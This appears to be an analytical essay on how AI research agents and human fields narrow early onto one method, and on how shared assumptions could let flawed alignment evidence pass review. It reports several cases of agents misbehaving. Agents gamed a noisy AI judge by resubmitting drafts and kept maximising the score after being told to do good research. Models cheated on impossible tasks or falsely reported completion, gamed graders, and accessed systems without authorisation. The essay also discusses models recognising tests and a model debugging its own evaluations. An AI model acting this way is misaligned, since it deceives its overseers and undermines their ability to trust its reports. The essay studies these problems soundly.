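Chen and colleagues tested the value of shared resources by removing them from the sycophancy search. The agents' best score after 150 methods was 23.3% with the forum and 17.1% without it. In a separate comparison, removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access did not detectably lower it.

Each figure comes from a single run. The two baseline runs differed by about six points, roughly as much as the forum appeared to add, so chance could account for the forum's whole effect. Even a real benefit wouldn't rule out crowding, because the forum may have helped the agents refine self-distillation faster without helping them find anything else. A laboratory can also delay or limit what agents see, instead of sharing everything or nothing.

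### Reruns and fresh starts

Separate teams of agents can make the same early choices without any contact. In Arcadia Impact's runs, four to six Claude agents typically work on a task for about 16 hours. They can read one another's findings, and a leaderboard ranks each submission on a test they can't see. One team had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. The team reached the maximum score almost at once and built harder tests of its own. When the researchers repeated the run with one agent fewer, the new team also decided that the metric was useless, built stronger tests and tried much the same strategies.

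Another task was to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed their opinions from Claude. The experimenters ran this task once with Claude Fable 5 and again with Opus 4.8, a different number of agents and more time. Although nobody had suggested it, both teams of agents used the same main evidence, which was the share of code changes written by Claude in Inspect, a software framework for evaluating AI models.

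The two teams worked separately, so the idea probably came from the task or from habits that Claude models share. This limits what a laboratory can gain by isolating its agents. In the example with five scientists, isolation helps because they have different luck, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that all of them are inclined to make.

The blog-post task also shows that an original instruction can outweigh a later correction. An AI judge scored the drafts, and the agents soon worked out that its scores were noisy. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score. The researchers then told them to do good research, but the agents still prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. Their assignment to argue for a fixed conclusion may have made this behaviour more likely.

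In the second run, one agent restarted with an empty context. It stopped resubmitting drafts and began to collect and analyse posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment. Then it lost first place on the leaderboard and immediately went back to trying to raise its score. The restart had cleared the agent's history but not the leaderboard or the instruction to maximise the score.

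## What does human research show about early choices that last?

Human research fields can stick with an early choice for decades. It is harder to show that they do so for bad reasons, since a method may last because it is good. The best evidence comes from fields that lost a leading scientist. In a recent case from alignment research, interpretability researchers returned to an idea that most of them had dropped.

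### Luck or merit

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the options. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard argument for path dependence in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Some technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more useful as more people use them, so even an accidental early lead attracts more users.

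Suppose researchers arrive one at a time and choose between methods A and B. Half of them would get 3 units more from A, and the other half 3 units more from B. Each earlier user of a method adds 1 unit to its value, through shared code and worked examples. At first everyone picks their own favourite. Once one method leads by four users, its 4-unit advantage outweighs anyone's 3-unit preference, and every later researcher chooses it. Such a lead takes 16 arrivals on average to develop, and the winner depends only on who happened to arrive first. The same process can select the worse method. If B would be better after a hundred people had worked on it but A is easier to start with, no single researcher gains by choosing B first.

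An urn makes the role of luck easier to see. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. After a first red draw, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so red is more likely to come up again. The final share of red, x, then has probability density 2x, and the chance that red ends with the majority is

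1 − (1/2)² = 75%

Early draws matter much more than later ones. If the urn already held 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red ball would raise red's chance of a final majority only from 50% to 54%. In Zollman's model, misleading results turn scientists against the better method, whereas in the urn one colour can gain a lasting lead without any results and without being better.

Drug development looks somewhat like the urn. *The clinical trials puzzle* (2023) found that developers keep returning to proteins that earlier drugs had targeted. One protein was the target of 175 drugs, 17% of the total, and developers tested only about 21 new targets a year. A model of their choices did not match the data without this preference.

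But developers may return to a protein because drugs against it have worked. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised this kind of objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They distinguished early choices that do no harm, choices that people regret only because of what they learn later, and choices that people could have recognized as mistakes and corrected at a reasonable cost. They argued that only the third kind is a real failure, and that convincing examples of it are rare. Premature narrowing is a mistake of this third kind.

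Liebowitz and Margolis's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which other economists had described as an inferior design that survived by luck. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) traced much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout to a poorly documented Navy study with links to the layout's inventor. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in switching to Dvorak.

To separate luck from merit, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, or a way to repeat the same process from the start. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had both in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let more than 14,000 people download unknown songs in separate online "worlds", each with its own visible download counts, and measured quality by the choices of a group that saw no counts. The best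 songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the others varied greatly between worlds. Nobody can rerun a scientific field like this, so researchers have to look for events that remove an early leader without changing the merits of the field's ideas.

### After a leading scientist dies

The death of a leading scientist is such an event. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper these scientists had led in their last five years of life, an algorithm collected the papers on the most similar topics, and Azoulay and colleagues treated each collection as a small subfield. They compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others built in the same way around papers by similar scientists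 who were still alive.

After the death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The dead scientist's own papers are not in these figures. Total output rose by about 5%, which could be chance. The growth among non-collaborators came almost entirely from papers that went on to be highly cited:

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
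|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are within the margin of error. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but the extra papers cited none of its earlier work.

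Few of the stars seem to have had formal power to block rivals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, non-collaborators' papers rose by 13% after the death of a more highly cited star and by about 4% after the death of a less cited one. Entry by outsiders also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, but these comparisons between subfields are only correlations.

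The study is strong evidence that a field's leader affects which ideas enter it. It is less clear whether this harms science as a whole. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Their papers also did not generally overturn the subfield's accepted views. Azoulay and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, partly because a young field may progress faster when its members share assumptions and methods.

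### Staying close to what is known

A field can also narrow without a dominant figure. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, modelled biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules linked by their discovered relationships. They inferred how scientists typically choose the next link to test from millions of articles published over 30 years. Scientists mostly stayed close to molecules already central to the network.

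The researchers then simulated thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network. The strategy scientists had actually used worked well early on, when much remained to be found around the central molecules. In mature fields, taking more risks and repeating fewer experiments would have uncovered the network faster. Yet according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, research became more conservative as fields aged. Rzhetsky and colleagues suggest that cautious choices probably help scientists' careers even though they slow discovery.

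How inefficient this looks depends on what counts as a discovery. In *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, Ball points out that learning how a known drug works can be very useful without adding a link. A simulation that rewards only new links will favour strategies that spread out. The change over time is more informative than the size of the inefficiency, because it suggests that a rule can be sensible when a field adopts it and wasteful twenty years later.

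What scientists happen to read may matter too. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) found that scientists combined two known facts into a new discovery sooner when the facts were originally closer together in the citation network. The study interprets this as path dependence, but facts may also be close because they are relevant to each other.

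A field's most-studied topics can change even when researchers strongly prefer familiar ones. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, studied three decades of discoveries about interactions between genes and between proteins in baker's yeast. Researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation, but the most-studied subjects changed much more often than expected by chance. In the urn, by contrast, a colour with a large early lead almost never loses it.

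### When tools choose the ideas

Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a machine learning idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had the basic training algorithm by the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to it. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors, chips originally designed for video games.

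Hooker's argument relies on historical cases, and an idea that never got suitable hardware would leave little evidence for historians. Still, agents in Anthropic's August study hardly used reinforcement learning under a half-hour training limit, which may be a small version of the problem.

AI tools may now affect what people study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. However, AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics, which Hao and colleagues attribute to a shift towards areas with plenty of data.

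A difference of 4.63% is small, and the cause is uncertain, since scientists in data-rich areas already had more reason to adopt AI. Most of these papers also used AI as an instrument, long before agents could run a project. The difference in citations may be more worrying, because if narrower work brings more recognition, individual scientists have little reason to avoid it.

### The return to single neurons

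Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its outputs. The neuron, a unit that outputs a single number called its activation, is an obvious place to start. Some neurons in early image models seemed to detect one recognisable thing, but researchers couldn't make sense of others. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer.

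The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if the concepts correspond to these pairs of activations:

(1, 0), (−0.50, 0.87), (−0.50, −0.87)

The network can tell the three concepts apart when only one is present at a time. But the first neuron helps represent all three, so someone who studied it alone would see an arbitrary mixture. Many researchers therefore stopped studying single neurons and trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer list.

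Early measurements supported this decision. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe two further objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread across many neurons.

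Researchers reopened the question in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata made a much broader challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had started the OpenAI project and helped introduce the idea of superposition in image models, but now argued that researchers had misread the original evidence.

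Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. These estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

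In November, Shone and Dunlap answered the three objections by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the Gospels. The pairing looks arbitrary, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Their outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Many neurons took part in recalling a fact, but they generally represented related concepts.

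In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also tested a larger Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers at each step, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text.

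These results don't settle the matter, because even if each neuron has a clear job, the whole computation could still be too large for a person to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000.

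### Was the first rejection premature?

Researchers had good reasons to move away from neurons. The ratings from 2023 were very poor, and experiments on toy models had shown that superposition can occur. Some of the later evidence also depended on newer models and on agents that could study large numbers of neurons.

Suppose that in 2023 there was a 10% chance that most neurons were interpretable, that a test with the tools of the time had a 20% chance of detecting this if it was true, and that detecting it was worth 100 units. The expected return from a test was 2 units, so a test that used resources worth 4 units was not worth running. If better tools raise the chance of detection to 60% and agents reduce the resources needed to 1 unit, the expected return rises to 6 units and the test is worth running. Skipping it was reasonable in 2023 but is now a mistake, even though nobody has learned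 anything new about neurons.

Researchers accepted superposition too early as the explanation for one circuit, even if the wider move to learned features was a reasonable bet. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. The two researchers already had the model, so checking the later neurons and looking for another example would probably have taken little work.

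Increasing returns may then have helped the new approach last. Each study of learned features left behind code and trained autoencoders that made the next study easier. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that few interpretability tools use neurons. Learned tools also lasted because they worked. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

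The field never completely stopped studying neurons either. Tigges and colleagues cite studies of them from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. This work gave later researchers methods and results to build on, which they would not have had if the field had dropped neurons entirely.

### What carries over to AI agents

A laboratory can restart agents from the same point and see whether they make the same choices, which nobody can do with a human field. If ten of twenty runs settle on one method and ten on another, with similar scores, early luck probably decided between them. If all twenty settle on the same method, luck had little effect. That method may be the best one available, or the agents may share a habit. More restarts can't distinguish between these explanations, so the laboratory would have to assign some runs to a neglected method and give it an equal budget.

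Some causes of conservatism in human researchers should be weaker in AI agents, which have no careers to protect and no senior colleagues to offend. A leaderboard might still discourage agents from trying new approaches, much as a dominant scientist discourages outsiders. A laboratory could test this by hiding the leading method and its code from half of its agent teams. This would imitate the deaths of prominent scientists that Azoulay and colleagues studied, but it would be inexpensive and repeatable.

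The teams might not respond as human fields did, however. After a star scientist's death, the new ideas came from people who drew on a different literature, whereas new copies of the same model would have the same training and probably many of the same preferences. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019) found that results about how drugs affect genes were more likely to replicate when they came from largely independent teams that used different methods and drew on different earlier papers. Copies of one model that all start from the same literature survey don't meet that description.

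## Why might a wrong assumption in alignment research escape correction?

Interpretability researchers could return to studying single neurons because moving away from them had done no irreversible harm. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment researchers may not always be able to go back and correct a mistake. If a laboratory wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, it may deploy the model before anyone discovers the error.

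Their argument doesn't depend on sabotage. They assume that the research agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal), although an agent may still cheat on a particular task. They also set aside the case in which researchers know they have failed to align a model.

### How an error could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues use "overall safety assessment" to mean an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. It could be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report or one person's judgement. A good assessment is calibrated, meaning that if a laboratory gave many models a 5% chance of scheming, about 5% of them would be scheming.

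Published risk verdicts are too few and too vague for anyone to check their calibration. Anthropic rated the overall risk from one model as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and later described the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 as low.

Researchers can test only proxies, so someone has to judge what the results imply. A model may behave honestly in a thousand staged conversations, but nobody has a verified answer to how much that reveals about how it would behave when running a company's servers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement of such questions is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They abandoned this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

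Training can then pass these flaws on to agents. If reviewers reward research that looks right to them, agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice and keep making the ones reviewers miss. Suppose half of an agent's errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and training removes 90% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. The agent now makes half as many errors, but 90% of them are hard to spot.

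Agents may make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more studies than people have time to read carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

There is already evidence that agents produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could easily catch the deception. Reviewers of alignment research have no such knowledge, so these figures don't show how often they miss errors.

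In most sciences, an error that reviewers miss tends to come out later, when another experiment fails or a product doesn't work. In alignment research on a sufficiently powerful model, the failure that exposes the error could be a catastrophe.

### Ten studies that share one assumption

Ten sound studies can mislead a laboratory that combines them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but that all accept the same theory of how models behave. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how large the error can be.

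Suppose a laboratory starts with even odds that its model is safe. A safe model passes every study, while an unsafe one passes each study a third of the time, so one pass raises the odds that the model is safe to 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, ten passes raise them to 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and that every model would pass every study if it were false. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is

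0.8 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.20001

A safe model always passes, so the odds in favour of "safe" are 1 to 0.20001, or about 5 to 1.

| Evidence | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| Three studies that share the assumption | 4.4 to 1 | 19% |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 5 to 1 | 17% |
| A thousand studies that share the assumption | 5 to 1 | 17% |
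| Ten that share it and one that does not | 15 to 1 | 6% |
| Ten that share it, after other research cuts the chance that it is false to 5% | 20 to 1 | 5% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind add almost nothing. The ten passes even raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%, because useless tests would produce a perfect record. The hypothesis most worth testing would then be that the assumption is wrong, so a laboratory that ran another ten similar studies would be narrowing prematurely.

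The example is a severe case because a false assumption makes the studies completely useless. If unsafe models still failed each study 20% of the time when the assumption was false, ten passes would give odds of about 47 to 1. That is much better than 5 to 1 but far below 59,049 to 1.

A laboratory could reduce the problem by checking which studies have something in common, such as an interpretability technique. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that errors can be correlated across a group of studies even when they aren't correlated between any two of them. Suppose studies A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and C is wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. The errors of any two studies are then independent, but all three studies are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent.

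How closely failures are linked can also change suddenly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used data from years when house prices had mostly risen to estimate how often mortgages would default together. Defaults looked only weakly related until prices fell across the United States and many borrowers defaulted at once. In alignment, a set of studies might be valid only while models can't deliberately influence their own training. If a new model gains that ability, the studies could all be wrong about it, even though they were right about every earlier model.

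Shared doubts do less harm when an argument needs all its parts to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. If the components were independent, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the components were either all true or all false, the same confidence in each would give 99.3% confidence in the conclusion, so assuming independence would be too cautious. Treating several studies of the same claim as independent can instead make a reviewer overconfident. A safety case usually contains both kinds of reasoning, so one general correction for correlation won't work.

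### An assumption behind many real tests

Most behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's published assessment of that model, questions this assumption. When asked, Opus 4.8 distinguished tests from real deployment data with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

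A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so Anthropic checked for a difference by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then deceived, cooperated with misuse and left out important information moderately more often. However, as a control, Anthropic also suppressed one meaningless internal pattern, which reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly as much as suppressing the test representations did. The change in behaviour may therefore have come partly from disturbing the model. Anthropic saw no immediate high risk in these results.

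The same assessment shows how a different method can reveal thoughts that a model never wrote down, which reading more of its written reasoning could not do. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8's written reasoning included speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. When Anthropic decoded the model's internal activations instead, it found signs of gaming the grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. The second figure may be too high, because it depends on the prompt and includes some cases that Anthropic considers harmless.

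### Judging whether research is broad enough

Bowkis and colleagues note that the breadth of a body of research is also hard to judge. To notice that ten studies share an assumption, a reviewer has to think of an alternative to it. A reviewer who takes the assumption for granted may see ten very different experiments, and those experiments may have high idea entropy despite sharing the assumption.

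Aviation had a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers carefully checked that autopilots met their specifications, yet some aircraft flew into the ground with the autopilot working as specified. Human-factors researchers, who came from outside that engineering tradition, pointed out that some pilots had lost track of which mode the autopilot was in. More tests against the specification would not have found this problem.

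People may also become less involved in choosing research directions as automation advances. If agents propose the directions and people act like a funding body, people will mostly choose among options that the agents thought of. Agents from a second company might not suggest the missing options, since models from different providers often propose similar ideas.

Part of this task is easier to supervise than it might seem. Engineers who test vehicles often list relevant situations, measure how many their tests have covered, and add new ones as they discover them. An alignment laboratory could do the same for different types of conversation, tools and lengths of task. It would then notice if forty studies of sycophancy had all used factual questions. But the list would still miss any type of situation that nobody had thought of, and good coverage wouldn't prove that the tests measured the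 right behaviour.

### From one model to the next

Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, each newly deployed model helps align and assess its successor. Assessing a new model therefore also requires estimating whether people will be able to judge the research it produces.

People currently design most metrics. For example, they invented "performance gap recovered" before any agent tried to raise it. If agents start to design metrics, a subtle flaw in one metric could affect every later study that optimises for it. Some of these steps already happen.

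| Link | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents optimise metrics that people chose | Observed in both Anthropic studies |
| A narrow metric leads agents to methods that fail elsewhere | Observed in the prompt-injection team with a single benchmark |
| Models invent test scenarios and judge the results | Observed, with instructions and scoring rules set beforehand |
| A weaker model trains a stronger one to behave better | Observed in one experiment |
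| A model helps to assess a newer one | Observed |
| Agents invent the metrics that later agents optimise | Projected |
| A flaw survives several generations and leads a laboratory to deploy a scheming model | Projected |

Models already do much of the assessment of other models. Anthropic ran about 2,600 audit sessions on Opus 4.8 using Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7, one to probe the model and the other to score it. Opus 4.7 also summarised training transcripts so that Anthropic could screen them for worrying behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that evaluators from the same family may agree because they share assumptions. Outside groups also tested Opus 4.8, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests included a smaller set of scenarios similar to Anthropic's, run with the same auditing tool, Petri.

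A model can help assess itself. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for that model's own evaluations, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its results. Anthropic has also included a section called "Claude's review of this assessment" in an alignment assessment.

Research agents and their evaluators can also come from the same model family. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, Claude models surveyed the literature, proposed the methods, approved the code and sorted the ideas into groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the main Petri audits. The public benchmarks were a partial safeguard, because other researchers had built them and some used fixed scoring rules instead of a model's judgement.

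People still make important choices in automated behavioral audits. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's method, reports that people wrote about 1,150 scenario descriptions, which models used to conduct and score 2,300 sessions. Any mistakes in the descriptions would come from the people who wrote them, but the models could all make the same scoring mistake.

Anthropic says it might eventually want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. In a first test of this idea, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. The two models were close, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The researchers could also compare the result with the released Opus 4.8, which wouldn't be possible with a new model.

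Petri was no longer an independent check in that experiment, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score. The comparison with the released model also used that score. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Those checks would catch some ways of gaming the audit, but they can't replace a test that wasn't used in the search.

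### Would correction really come too late?

Real-world failures still correct some mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic began an in-depth analysis of both sets of events, though they were far less severe than the catastrophe that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

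If large failures usually follow smaller ones of the same kind, laboratories will often get a warning. But a scheming model would try to avoid any failure that gave it away. Incidents therefore reveal carelessness better than they reveal the property an overall safety assessment is supposed to estimate.

People may also protect themselves by trusting AI-written research less. A million studies by agents might then change opinions only as much as a few thousand by people would, and decision-makers would mostly keep their existing beliefs. The main harm would be wasted research, and there would be less danger of false confidence.

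This is plausible, but giving every study the same discount doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. If the laboratory in the earlier example counted each pass as 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, ten passes would still produce odds of 58 to 1, when the correct figure is 5 to 1, and a hundred passes would produce odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1. The right discount depends on how many studies there are, what they share, and how much people trust the agents.

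### Starting with research that people can check

Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

- "Number-go-up" work, where success means improving a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts text.
- "Normal science", where people have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with further experiments or mathematics.
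- "Conceptual research", such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, where people must rely mainly on thinking and argument when they judge the work.

Carlsmith considers much of alignment research to be normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is more worried about conceptual research, where experts often keep disagreeing. He argues that safety cases are at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also notes that people can usually try again after a failed attempt to improve capabilities, but may not be able to after relying on a flawed safety case.

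Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues largely agree about the danger in the final assessment. They disagree more about how far easily checked research can prepare people for it. Carlsmith suggests using automated experiments to improve how people evaluate everything else. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

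Experiments like these would show which methods work when someone knows the answer, but they can't directly show whether those methods generalise to problems where nobody does. Normal science also involves more judgement than it may appear to. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent searching for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model does.

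Chen and colleagues make a narrower case for starting with failures that benchmarks already measure. In response to Bowkis and colleagues, they argue that in their own study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This overstates the benchmark's independence, because people chose which benchmarks to use after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate. The single-benchmark experiments showed how much that choice can matter.

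Measurable failures are a sensible place to start. When a method worked on one benchmark and failed on others, the researchers could find out within days, without putting anyone at risk. Such experience could help teach laboratories how much to trust a benchmark result. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Making a large body of research easier to judge

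For the harder tasks, Bowkis and colleagues consider two approaches. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two agents argue over a claim until their disagreement comes down to a point a person can check. Existing scalable oversight methods have no good way to recombine many uncertain answers that depend on one another.

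They also propose condensing a large body of research into a few new studies that capture its findings. To score the condensed version, a separate agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the full collection. People could then examine the new studies closely instead of skimming thousands.

Condensing a set of studies might make a shared assumption easier to see, but scoring the condensed version on how well it predicts the studies' conclusions wouldn't reward exposing that assumption. If the assumption led every study to a wrong conclusion, a condensed version that repeated the assumption could predict those conclusions perfectly. Having an agent pick the most important papers has a similar weakness, because people would then depend on its judgement of what matters.

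Another proposal is to test agents directly on predicting groups of related events whose outcomes researchers already know. Researchers could then see whether the agents underestimated how often several predictions fail together. Safety engineers also use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how uncertain claims depend on one another, to calculate the claims' combined probability. These networks would help with links that someone has identified, but not with an assumption missing from the diagram.

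Bowkis and colleagues also suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. The hidden error could be a false assumption shared by ten otherwise careful studies. The organisers would know that the evidence was much weaker than it looked, and could check whether the reviewers' odds were closer to 5 to 1 or to 59,049 to 1.

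## How should effort be divided among competing research directions?

A laboratory that wants studies with different assumptions has to put some of its agents on directions it considers less promising. This is worthwhile when extra agents would add little to the favoured direction, but it can waste the whole effort when a direction needs many agents before it produces anything. Philosophers of science worked out much of this for human scientists, who choose their own projects. The problem is easier for a laboratory in one respect, because it can tell its agents what to work on.

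### Working on the less likely theory

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined eighteenth-century chemists choosing between the phlogiston theory, with a 51% chance of being true, and Lavoisier's new chemistry, with 49%. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, nobody develops the other one until a single experiment reverses the odds, and then everyone switches at once. The community would do better with some chemists working on each theory.

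Kitcher also gives a real example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

In Kitcher's model, each method has a return function, the probability that it solves the problem when n people work on it. One version is

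p × (1 − exp(−kn))

where p is the chance that the method can work at all and k measures how much each extra person adds.

Suppose a laboratory has ten agents and two directions, exactly one of which is right. Direction A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If a direction is right, n agents solve it with probability 1 − exp(−n/3), as if each agent had an independent 28% chance. Ten agents on A succeed 67.5% of the time. Six on A and four on B succeed 82.6% of the time:

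0.7 × (1 − exp(−6/3)) + 0.3 × (1 − exp(−4/3)) = 0.605 + 0.221 = 0.826

The tenth agent on A adds about one percentage point, while the first agent on B adds 8.5. In the best division, one more agent would add the same amount to either direction. With this return function, A should therefore get

ln(p_A / p_B) / k

more agents than B, which is about 2.5 in the example. The size of the team doesn't appear in this formula. Ten agents should divide roughly six to four, but a hundred should divide roughly 51 to 49.

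### When the answer reverses

The next table shows the chance of success for several divisions of ten agents. The third column assumes that the laboratory has the probabilities backwards and B has the 70% chance. The last column keeps the original probabilities but assumes that a direction with fewer than eight agents yields nothing.

| Agents on A and B | Original example | Probabilities reversed | Eight agents needed |
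|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 67.5% | 28.9% | 67.5% |
| 9 and 1 | 75.0% | 48.3% | 66.5% |
| 6 and 4 | 82.6% | 77.5% | 0% |
| 5 and 5 | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0% |

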